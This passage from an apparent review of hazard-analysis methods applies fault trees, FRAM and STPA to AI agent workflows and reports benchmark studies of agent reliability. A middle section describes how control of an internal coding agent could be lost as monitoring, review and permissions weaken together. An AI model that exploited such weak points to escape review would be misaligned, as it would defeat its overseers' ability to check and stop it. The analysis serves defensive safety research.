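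An analyst who thinks in terms of failed parts might reason that one agent at its limit contributes only 3, while two contribute 6. The tree would then have a combination gate that requires two of the four agents to exceed their limits. The probability that a normal score exceeds 3 is 0.00135, and four agents form six pairs, so the estimate is

6 × 0.00135² ≈ 0.000011,

which is 0.0011 per cent, or one invoice in about 91,000.

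The true probability depends on the total score. Because the scores are independent, their variances add, so the total has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A total of 6 is therefore three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.135 per cent, or about one invoice in 740. That is more than 120 times the tree's estimate.

If the agents tend to deviate in the same direction, the total varies more. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance becomes

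4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10,

because each of the six pairs adds twice its correlation. The standard deviation is now about 3.16, which puts the threshold at 6 / 3.16 ≈ 1.90 standard deviations. The probability of a wrong payment is about 2.9 per cent, or one invoice in 35.

| | Independent agents | Correlation of 0.5 between each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that at least two of four agents exceed their limits | 0.0011% | 0.038% |
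| Probability that the total exceeds 6 | 0.135% | 2.9% |
| Share of wrong payments in which every agent is within its limit | 76% | 85% |

The last row gives the share of resonance failures, calculated by numerical integration. Even with independent agents, about three-quarters of the wrong payments happen while every agent is within its limit. An investigator who checked each agent separately would find nothing wrong in those cases.

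The table also shows that common-cause data would not correct this tree's estimate. Knowing exactly how often two agents exceed their limits together would raise it only to 0.038 per cent, which is still about 75 times too low. The larger error is that the tree counts breaches of limits, while the harm depends on a total.

### Better models of the same sum

A competent fault-tree analyst could produce a much more accurate estimate than 0.0011 per cent. Stamatelatos and colleagues require the causes at each gate to be necessary and sufficient, and the two-of-four gate meets neither condition. Two breaches are not necessary, because four scores of 1.6 add up to 6.4 without any breach. They are also not sufficient, because when two independent agents exceed their limits, the other two scores keep the total at 6 or less about a third of the time.

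One remedy is to use finer events. If all four agents score above 1.5, the total must exceed 6. If the agents are independent, the probability of this is 0.0668⁴, or about 0.0020 per cent, so this one cut set is nearly twice as probable as the whole two-of-four tree. The analyst could get as close to the true figure as necessary by adding more combinations of smaller deviations, but the cut sets would become numerous and overlap.

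Dynamic fault trees add gates for failures that depend on the order of events. An analyst can convert such a tree into a Markov model, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities or rates. Here the states could be ranges of the running total, which goes up or down as each agent adds its deviation.

Tolerance analysis is more direct. Mechanical engineers use it to check whether a stack of parts will fit when each part is slightly too thick or too thin. In its worst-case form, the analyst divides the threshold among the parts. If four agents each stay within a limit of 1.5, their total cannot exceed 6. But each agent would exceed 1.5 on 6.7 per cent of invoices, so about 24 per cent of invoices would have at least one breach if the agents were independent. If every breach went to the clerk, the company would lose much of the benefit of using agents. A limit on the total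 would stop only the dangerous invoices, which are 0.135 per cent of the total number, or 2.9 per cent if the agents are correlated.

A simulation needs hardly any theory. A program can draw four scores a million times and count how often their total exceeds 6. The count would be about 1,350 with independent agents and about 29,000 with correlated ones.

Any of these methods can represent the sum, but only after someone has realised that the deviations add up and has estimated the threshold and the correlation. FRAM alone doesn't provide those estimates or a probability. Its advocates can claim only that it helps people notice the combination.

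### Noticing the combination

All six basic events in the invoice tree are breaches of a limit or plain mistakes. None of them happened on the Wednesday when the company paid Tarn Fixings Ltd for goods that came from Tarn Fixings (Northern) Ltd. A FRAM analyst would have recorded the shortened name, the inexact amount and the freely worded report as ordinary variability and followed each to the next function. Somebody is then more likely to ask what happens when these variations coincide.

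Fault-tree analysts have a reasonable answer, because they count more than broken parts as faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its operator gave the command. The bridge worked as designed, but its opening is still a fault. An analyst could likewise treat a permitted short name as a fault on a day when two firms share it. Anyone who knew the facts could draw the Wednesday case as one AND gate with four inputs. The handbook's foreword also warns that serious accidents can emerge from several frequent and "nearly benign" events, and that such combinations are often more detrimental to safety than rare single mishaps. It credits probabilistic methods, including fault trees, with showing the need to look for them.

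The two methods therefore differ more in what they lead analysts to ask than in what their diagrams can express. Several habits of fault-tree practice draw attention away from the combinations that matter in agent workflows. Analysts include only faults they consider realistic, and they may not consider a permitted abbreviation a fault. They generally leave out errors of commission, in which a person takes an inappropriate action rather than omitting a required one, because the list of possible actions is open-ended, as it is for an agent that can choose among many tools. Analysts also cut feedback loops, so a tree never shows a system causing its own failure. If a writing agent and a reviewing agent send a draft back and forth, a deviation could grow with each round, and the tree would not show that growth.

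A fault tree's main advantage is that it gives a probability, but calculating one requires data. Analysts can often get this data for industrial hardware. *A reliability analysis method for Christmas tree in operating conditions* (Wang, Li and Ren, 2026) studied a Christmas tree, the assembly of valves on top of an underwater oil or gas well. The study used failure records from a database of offshore equipment to calculate a rate of 25.82 failures per million hours, or one every 4.42 years.

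Language-model systems have no such history. Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for them because nobody can list every possible outcome or estimate how often each occurs, especially when an attacker adapts to the defences. They recommend fault trees as a qualitative aid and accept that probabilities will become more useful as data accumulate. Their objection is strong for an agent with open-ended tasks and weaker for a narrow workflow such as invoice payment, where a developer can define a wrong payment and run thousands of test invoices. Even then, a failure rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

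FRAM's advantage is less certain than its advocates suggest. Its good questions are valuable only if they help analysts find combinations that others overlook, and FRAM showed limited predictive ability in the driving-simulator test by Grabbe and colleagues. Comparisons on the same incident provide some more evidence.

### One incident, two analyses

On 9 February 2003, a Norwegian Air Shuttle Boeing 737 was approaching Oslo when controllers moved it to a different runway because a sweeping crew was on the first. The approach controller then asked the pilots to change to the tower's radio frequency, which they took almost a minute and a half to do. Meanwhile, the glide slope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the right angle, stopped working. The tower announced the failure on its own frequency, which the pilots were not yet using. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft descended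 to 460 feet above the ground, 1,100 feet too low. The crew had not noticed how low they were, but they broke off the approach because they were still in cloud and drifting sideways. They later landed normally.

*Comparing a multi-linear (STEP) and systemic (FRAM) method for accident analysis* (Herrera and Woltjer, 2009) applied both methods to this incident. In STEP (sequentially timed events plotting), the analyst gives each actor a row, places each action on a common timeline, and draws arrows from earlier events to later ones. STEP yields no probability, but *Models and methods for collision analysis* groups it with fault trees as a linear method that breaks an accident into parts.

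The STEP analysis identified three safety problems. The aircraft had no contact with the tower, the pilots had not coordinated a change of roles, and they did not know how low they were. The FRAM analysis described 19 functions and rated the working conditions for each, following the early version of the method. It linked the late frequency change to the way pilots normally interact when one has much more experience than the other. It also showed that pilots had formal limits on late runway changes while tower controllers had none. From the couplings, Herrera and Woltjer derived a new safeguard, in which the tower contacts approach control whenever an expected flight does not report on the tower's frequency. They concluded that STEP helps show what happened, while FRAM also helps explain how and why.

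This is encouraging for FRAM but does not isolate the method's effect. The official report contained little about normal variability, so the researchers interviewed pilots and controllers to complete the FRAM model. An analyst using a STEP chart might have learned about the missing limits from the same interviews. FRAM deserves some credit for making the interviews necessary, but a fair test would give separate teams the same information. The whole study also took substantial work, with 50 people taking part in interviews and workshops. Herrera and Woltjer did not report the effort for each method separately, and they called for analyses of more incidents before generalising. The incident was also not a pure resonance failure, since the glide-slope equipment had broken down.

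The suitable method may depend on the kind of incident as well as the system. In *Study on developments in accident investigation methods*, a report for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) classified methods by how tightly coupled a system is and how fully people can describe it. They put nuclear power in the category that needs methods such as FRAM, but found that most incidents the industry investigates belong to a simpler category that suits other methods. Agent workflows could show the same pattern. If most wrong payments come from a misread account number, a full FRAM study of each would waste effort.

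### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lies between fault trees and FRAM. Like a fault-tree analyst, an STPA analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback going up. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst writes causal scenarios that explain why a controller might do any of these things.

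In the invoice workflow, the risk agent controls whether the clerk sees an invoice. One unsafe control action is "the risk agent lets an invoice through when its supplier is not on file". A causal scenario is that the match report wrongly identifies the new supplier as an existing one. In STPA, as in FRAM, no component has to fail for this to happen. The remedy could be a rule that sends every invoice without an order number to the clerk. This would have stopped Wednesday's payment whatever combination of small variations caused it, without anyone having to foresee that combination. STPA is less suited to showing how several small deviations add up, because the analyst classifies control actions as safe or unsafe and does not track the size of deviations from one function to the next.

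Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method than STPA, starts with the ways in which each part or step could fail and traces the consequences forward. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2016 study by Pawlicki's team that applied both methods to radiosurgery, a treatment that aims concentrated radiation at a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of which exceeded the team's threshold for high risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios, with no ranking.

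The larger number indicates how much material a team has to sort, but it does not prove that STPA found more real dangers, because one unsafe action can have many scenarios. FMEA has the opposite weakness. As Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, it examines single faults and does not consider combinations, yet three-quarters of the 62 studies in the radiotherapy review used it. An organisation that relied mainly on FMEA for its agents would have little chance of finding a resonance failure in advance. The review also gives reason for caution about fault-tree probabilities. Its two studies that relied on fault trees alone, from Canada in 2007 and Turkey in 2022, both took their probabilities from expert judgement, so these have the same weakness as the expert ratings in a FRAM simulation.

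### A risk score for agent failure paths

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to both explain how an agent system fails and quantify the remaining risk. They argue that methods such as STPA explain the mechanism of failure but don't measure the risk, and that statistical methods do the reverse.

They describe failures with a fixed vocabulary of seven system layers (physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and time) and five ways each layer can fail (corruption, delay, omission, replay and "coupling abuse"). A failure path is an ordered list of layers, each with its type of failure, and every step must follow a connection that exists in the system. In the warehouse robot example, corrupted sensor readings corrupt the data, the computation then runs late, and the robot misses its deadline for stopping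 and moves unsafely.

The risk score for a path is

Risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K.

F is the frequency of the threat, R how easily it can reach the system, E how easily an attacker can exploit the weakness, S the severity of the final outcome, and A the amplification of the damage along the way. K measures how effective the controls are. Karim and colleagues calculate K with a Markov model in which the system can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic. K is the probability of reaching the catastrophic state within a set time without the controls, divided by the same probability with them, so it equals 1 when the controls have no effect.

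For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 with the controls in place. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.77 without the controls. The risk score is 2,563,283. In 5,000 simulated runs with uncertain inputs, the average score was similar but the scores varied widely, with one run in twenty above about 6.8 million. The second example, an agent that processes loan documents at a bank, has a K of 1.339 and a risk score of 966,412.

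The scores are not in units of money or injury, and Karim and colleagues say that readers should use them only for comparison. Even the comparison mostly reflects what the researchers assumed about the damage. The robot's score is 2.65 times the bank agent's, and multiplying assumed severity by assumed amplification gives almost the same ratio, 2.64 (1.8 million × 1.65 for the robot and 0.9 million × 1.25 for the bank agent). The remaining factors almost cancel out. The simulation cannot correct for these assumptions because it draws its values from ranges around them.

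The framework also assumes an adversary and treats every step on a path as a failure of some kind, so it suits attacks and fault cascades. On the Wednesday of the wrong payment, nobody attacked the company and every output was within its limit, so the path would have had no first step. A single path also does not fit that case because a shortened name and a late supplier file had to reach the matching agent together. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the factors above the line as independent and does not yet cover the overlapping controls of several agents.

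K is useful because it replaces an expert's rating with a ratio of two probabilities that a developer could measure. It would work for resonance failures too. In the constructed example with four deviation scores, a company could move its agents to four different language models. If that reduced the correlation from 0.5 to zero, the probability of a wrong payment would fall from 2.9 to 0.135 per cent, and K would be about 21. If the four models still tended to deviate on the same invoices, K would be close to 1.

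## Hazard-modelling studies of agent deployments

The invoice workflow is an invented example. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM to a more realistic case, a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. They studied how the company could lose control of the agent, meaning that staff could no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use fault trees because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

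The company is a composite that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from AI developers' publications, current laws and research on controlling agents. They do not claim that any real company works exactly this way. The deployment is an agent workflow because it includes other language models besides the coding agent. One reviews the agent's code before a person does, and others monitor the records of its sessions.

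### Six functions and one decision

The FRAM model has four foreground functions and two background ones, which come last in the table.

| Function | Carried out by | Receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Agent's code and explanation, coding standards, security training | Task prompt, approvals during the session, proposed change |
| To generate and execute code changes | Coding agent | Task prompt, approvals, existing code, instructions and permissions, computing power | Code and explanation, session logs |
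| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | Proposed change, review rules, risk score | Accepted code, updated codebase |
| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Monitoring models, human analyst | Session logs, accepted code, alert thresholds, logging tools | Risk score |
| To provide development infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | – | Computing power, system access, logging tools |
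| To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints | Safety team, security staff, leadership | – | Instructions, permissions, review rules, thresholds, standards, training |

The couplings form three loops. In the first, the developer and the agent exchange prompts, approvals and code. In the second, accepted code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. In the third, the monitor scores the risk of accepted code, and that score affects later decisions on what to accept. An analyst would have to break all three loops to draw a fault tree.

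Integration is where the company accepts or rejects each change. Carlucci and colleagues count four independent sources of variation that meet in this decision: the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules, and the monitor's risk score. These sources are not fully independent. The agent's code reaches the reviewer inside the developer's submission, so a developer who has trusted the agent adds no separate check. The people who write the review rules also set the monitoring thresholds. Monitoring takes place after a session ends, so the risk score may arrive too late to affect the decision. Such dependence can greatly increase risk, and in the example with four deviation scores, correlation made a wrong payment more than 20 times as likely.

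To rate the agent's variability, the researchers had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology varies little. They describe the agent's output as varying as much as a person's, but at machine speed and without the accountability and situational awareness that restrain people. They suggest extending the method to cover functions that are neither human nor conventional technology, although Hollnagel's exception for complicated software already permits the override.

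### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

For each important feature of the model, Carlucci and colleagues asked what would happen if several functions were at the acceptable end of their range at once, and they identified four patterns.

In the first, correlated control drift, the safeguards weaken together over weeks or months. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, and nobody updates the agent's instructions after a model upgrade. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but they all stem from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent. Because the safeguards weaken together, a problem that gets past one becomes more likely to get past the rest.

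Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of faults, independently of one another. Together they miss one fault in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each safeguard's miss rate drifts up to double that, 20 per cent, together they miss eight in 1,000, or eight times as many. If the company had set a limit of 25 per cent for each safeguard, none of them would have crossed it.

In the second pattern, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly when the company upgrades the underlying model, but the monitoring still uses settings that staff chose for the old one. This mismatch could occur if staff start using the new model before anyone has finished testing it or adjusted the monitoring. The pattern requires only one known change and one omission, rather than several coinciding variations, and Reid and colleagues' advice to retest any updated agent already covers part of it.

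In the third pattern, codebase saturation, the agent writes code and an explanation, the developer submits them, the reviewers accept them, and the agent reads the result before its next task. Over several months, more of the tests, documentation and examples come to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent habitually leaves out a check for missing data, its tests would probably not cover that check either, and in time code that included it might seem unusual. The deviation grows with each round, but it starts with a consistent bias, which is closer to a small defect than to ordinary variability.

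In the fourth pattern, the agent's explanation influences the people who review its code. Reviewers read the explanation before or alongside the code, then tend to check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is right. Carlucci and colleagues stress that time pressure is not the cause, because what reviewers read first can anchor even careful ones. The AI reviewer may not help much if it shares the coding agent's blind spots.

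Only the first pattern clearly fits the definition of a resonance failure. The fourth causes harm only when the code is faulty, so it is better described as a fault cascade that the reviewer fails to damp. It falls outside the definition because Carlucci and colleagues treat subtly incorrect code with security defects as part of the agent's normal range, whereas ordinary variability covers only what is acceptable for the activity. They also set no numerical limits in advance, so nobody could use their model to decide whether a particular bad outcome came from a broken part or from a combination of sound ones.

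They discarded two other candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting these rejections was useful because an analysis that accepted every candidate would deserve little trust.

### Findings from STECA and STPA

Carlucci and colleagues also used two methods from Leveson's tradition. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is used when an organisation has described how a system should operate but has not settled the details. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish such a description in one document, so the researchers compiled one from published safety policies, risk reports and laws.

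The STECA analysis produced about 50 points, most of them about missing or unclear information. The sources did not identify who was responsible for several tasks, including pausing or restricting a model. They described tools for enforcing policies but did not specify who keeps the policies up to date. They named someone who could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could reduce it. These are gaps in the public record, and a company may have filled them internally.

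The STPA analysis covered three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineers, and the coding agent. It identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. One was issuing the command to stop the agent only after it had produced something harmful. This could happen if the warning arrives late or if the approval procedure takes too long, even when everyone follows it correctly.

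According to Carlucci and colleagues, STPA finds gaps in the design of controls, while FRAM finds ways in which well-designed controls can degrade. The two methods' results overlap more than this suggests. The researchers link every FRAM pattern to at least one of the eight STPA hazards. The STPA scenarios also include excessive trust in the agent, staff who stop reacting to warnings after many false alarms, and code that is safe in isolation but creates a vulnerability when combined with the rest of the system. FRAM was therefore not needed to raise these topics, but it explained more fully how everyday adjustments could lead to the hazards. The same team applied all three methods in parallel, so the study cannot show what separate teams would have found with each.

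### From patterns to predictions

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their FRAM analysis. It relies on public documents, so it models work-as-imagined, although the method is meant for work-as-done. They did not test whether any of the patterns occur. The analysis assumes that people and systems do their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring. A language model helped to identify couplings and suggest patterns, and this may have affected which ones the researchers considered.

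One proposal is for companies to track how much agent activity their monitoring covers, how long staff take to act on an alert, how many changes the agent produces per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Companies would publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

These indicators would be more informative if the company also planted harmless faults and recorded which safeguards caught them. Each pattern would then lead to a testable prediction.

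| Pattern | Data needed | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls drift together | Monthly figures on exceptions, alert thresholds, changes per reviewer and planted faults missed | The safeguards loosen over the same months, and more planted faults get past all of them | Some safeguards tighten as others loosen, and no more faults get through |
| A model upgrade outdates the monitoring | Planted faults detected in the weeks before and after an upgrade | Detection falls at the upgrade and recovers once staff adjust the monitoring | Detection stays level, or was already falling |
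| Agent-written code becomes the standard | Share of tests written by the agent, and faults found by independently written tests | As the agent's share grows, its own tests miss more of the faults that independent tests find | Both sets of tests keep finding the same faults |
| The explanation anchors the reviewer | Planted faults missed by reviewers who do or do not see the explanation, assigned at random | Reviewers who see the explanation miss more faults | They miss the same number or fewer |

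The proposed indicators would not be enough for the second and third patterns. Detection could fall even if a monitor covered every session, because the monitor might not recognise the new model's mistakes. None of the indicators measures how many of the tests the agent wrote.

The fourth prediction is the easiest to check because it requires only some programmers and code with known faults, not access to an AI company. It could easily prove false, since an explanation might help reviewers notice when the code does something other than what the explanation describes. The first prediction is the hardest to check, because each company provides only one history and its staff may loosen several safeguards for good reasons. But if a FRAM analysis forecast an increase in missed faults before the data existed, and the increase then occurred, that would be direct evidence that the method can give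 advance warning.

### Six failure modes and how to test for them

In the Gradient Institute's 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues describe six ways an organisation's agents can fail together and suggest tests for each, rather than modelling one deployment. All their illustrations are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | Illustration | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A misread sales figure leads to unnecessary orders | Fault cascade |
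| Communication failure | Two agents give the word "stable" different meanings | Possibly a resonance failure |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model miss the same new fraud | Common-cause failure |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents adopts one member's preference for social media and neglects other sales channels | Fault cascade |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge | Possibly a resonance failure |
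| Mixed motives | One agent splits large orders to avoid another agent's approval limit | Conflict of goals |

The communication example involves a power cut. An agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The sudden demand causes a second power cut. Reid and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the two meanings rather than to an error. But the announcement was false and dangerous, so an investigator could reasonably call it a component failure.

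The pricing example is closer to resonance. "Theory of mind" here means an agent's ability to allow for what other agents know and will do. A forecasting agent predicts a 300 per cent surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent places a large order, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250 per cent. Customers lose interest just as the stock arrives. Either decision might have been sensible without the other. However, the failure comes from two large, conflicting decisions rather than several small variations that add up. A FRAM analyst could have found the problem by noticing that price affects how much stock the company needs, but no coupling passes the price to the inventory agent.

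Reid and colleagues suggest testing for this kind of problem by having each agent write down, in one sentence before each action, what it expects the others to do. The tester then compares these predictions with what happens. In the consoles example, the inventory agent might predict a price cut. Repeated wrong predictions would show which hand-offs rest on false assumptions, and a FRAM analyst could use them to look for missing couplings.

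The guide recommends testing in four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot, and full use with monitoring. Each stage gives more realistic evidence than the last, but mistakes can do more damage. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear later. They regard simulation as the main tool before deployment. They advise testers to use the agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, repeat each run many times, and vary the wording of the prompts slightly.

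Running a system repeatedly is a slow way to find rare failures. In the example with four independent deviation scores, one invoice in 740 led to a wrong payment, so a tester would need to simulate about 2,200 invoices for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately stressing the system, for example with ambiguous instructions, missing information, unavailable tools or a malfunctioning agent.

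They also suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and real use. If the simulation fails in 1 per cent of runs and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for a 5 per cent failure rate. This is sensible for failures that the simulation produces, but it does not help with those it never produces, because their estimated rate stays at zero whatever the factor.

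Most of these stress tests introduce something broken or abnormal, so they mainly reveal fault cascades. A test for resonance failures would keep every agent within its limits but push several of them close to those limits at the same time. In the invoice workflow, a tester could combine a shortened supplier name, an order amount that only just matches and a late supplier file, then check for wrong payments. Testers could use FRAM to choose which combinations to try first, and simulation to find out whether those combinations cause harm. Neither Carlucci and colleagues nor Reid and colleagues report such a test.

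### Language models as safety analysts

FRAM takes so much labour that organisations may want language models to do the analysis. Early results were poor. In a 2024 example from MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, ChatGPT was given the STPA handbook and asked to list the hazards of a communications satellite. It listed malfunctions such as a faulty thermal control system, but none of its answers met the handbook's definition of a hazard, a dangerous state of the whole system.

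Sujan and colleagues, who had Bard draft a FRAM analysis of emergency CT scans, also asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to model aircraft ground movements in the second part of their study. A fatal runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024 prompted the choice of topic. Given one long prompt for the functions and another for the hazards, ChatGPT produced 14 functions and four safety issues. Some details were inconsistent. For example, preparing to land had landing clearance as its input but was supposed to happen before clearance. The suggested remedies followed traditional safety thinking and made little use of the FRAM model.

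The researchers knew the hospital process well, so they could spot what Bard had left out. They had little expertise in air traffic control, and they warn that an analyst without such knowledge may never notice a gap. Bard improved its work when they asked it to criticise the model from the viewpoint of an experienced radiographer. It then mentioned staff shortages, anxious patients and scheduling that did not follow a neat sequence, all of which matter to work-as-done. When it took the role of an independent safety expert, it recommended root cause analysis, perhaps because there is much more writing about traditional methods than about resilience engineering.

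Sujan and colleagues were exploring ways of working with the models, so they did not score the results or compare them with human analysts' results. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini when each carried out STPA and FRAM by itself. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model applied systems thinking or built on its answers to earlier prompts. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious problem when using FRAM, because the method depends on consistent couplings between functions.

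Newer models, with software to guide them, can avoid some of these mistakes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26 of the 29 safety principles that the researchers had defined, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. The researchers counted a principle as recovered if certain wording appeared in the analysis, so the test did not measure whether the models could foresee accidents.

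A similar tool for FRAM could enforce the couplings that Bard left incomplete, but it could not create a blank entry for a function nobody had thought of, or supply local knowledge of how people balance one task against another.

Judging risk remains difficult for models as well. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses of cars prepared by certified engineers. All the cases involved a car that accelerates or applies power when it should not, in different traffic situations. Given a few examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing how the situation would lead to the hazardous event. On the standard risk categories, the best score was 0.261 on a measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1.

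When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly decided that no special safety measures were necessary in 41.0 per cent of cases, up from 14.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that many of the errors arose because the models left out critical details of the situation and misjudged whether people could still control the car. Stronger models may do better, and the study concerned cars rather than agent workflows. But a FRAM analyst also has to judge how the circumstances of a particular case change the effect of a variation, so a model's ability to list functions well is not evidence that its forecasts of resonance are reliable.

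## Repeated-run experiments on how agents vary

A resonance failure can happen only if the agents' outputs vary and the variations coincide. Researchers have studied the first condition by giving one agent the same task many times, and the second mainly by counting how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Success on average and success every time

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents built on three models. Each agent tried to fix the same 500 software bugs ten times. The share of bugs that an agent fixed varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical rounds. Results varied even when the temperature was set to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable word, because small rounding differences in the computers' parallel calculations can change which word is most probable.

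Repeated runs usually diverged within the first 1 per cent of their text. In one pair, the model Qwen3-32B began both runs with the same 93 words and word fragments. One run then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and looked through a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place, and the second succeeded. Each new word a model writes depends on the text it has already written, so a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different plan.

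An average score doesn't show how reliably an agent repeats its successes. Suppose one agent handles 80 per cent of invoices correctly on every attempt and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any invoice. Both average 80 per cent. Over five attempts at each invoice, the first agent gets 80 per cent of invoices right every time, but the second gets only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, right every time.

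Real agents fall between these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business requests, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. Their software checked the simulated company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports how often models answer a question correctly four times out of four. The last column of the table shows how often a model would succeed on every attempt if all tasks were equally hard. It is the average success rate raised to the power of the number of attempts.

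| Task | Model | Attempts | Average success | Success on every attempt | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business requests | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Business requests | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | Less than 0.01% |
| Software bugs | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Software bugs | Devstral 2 | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
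| Exam questions | Claude Fable 5.1 (low effort) | 4 | 78.2% | 69.6% | 37.4% |
| Exam questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (low effort) | 4 | 91.0% | 87.7% | 68.6% |

The rate of success on every attempt is far above the figure in the last column because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. The share of tasks with mixed results can still be large. Qwen3.8-27B completed 11 per cent of the business requests on all 20 attempts and 89 per cent at least once, so it had mixed results on 78 per cent.

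The newest models are more dependable on well-defined work. The gap between a model's average success rate and its rate of succeeding on every run shrank from 8.6 points in Fable 5.1 to 3.3 in Fable 5.2. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks requiring long sequences of calls to other software. When all five runs had to succeed, the strongest models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average, while the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 26.3 points below. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) compared three generations of models and found that newer ones usually solved tasks more reliably when they had plenty of computing power.

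A Princeton team reached a less favourable conclusion. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task and found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of its outcomes as

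(2p − 1)².

An agent that always fails gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. A newer model that sometimes solves a task that earlier models always failed is therefore more useful but less consistent.

Even current models vary considerably between runs on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) scored software engineering tasks with partial credit and measured the standard deviation between runs of the same task. It was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still had the steadiest overall score because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out, but that averaging doesn't help a supplier whose single invoice was processed in a bad run.

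### Variation among acceptable runs

Success rates mostly measure component failures, because a run that fails has usually gone outside any sensible limit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) comes closest to measuring ordinary variability. Six pairings of a coding agent and a model each tried 52 times to improve the same starting code. The study scored the results by AUC, a standard measure of how well a program separates two classes, and set aside runs that broke a task rule. Every remaining run improved on the starting code. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average, more than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

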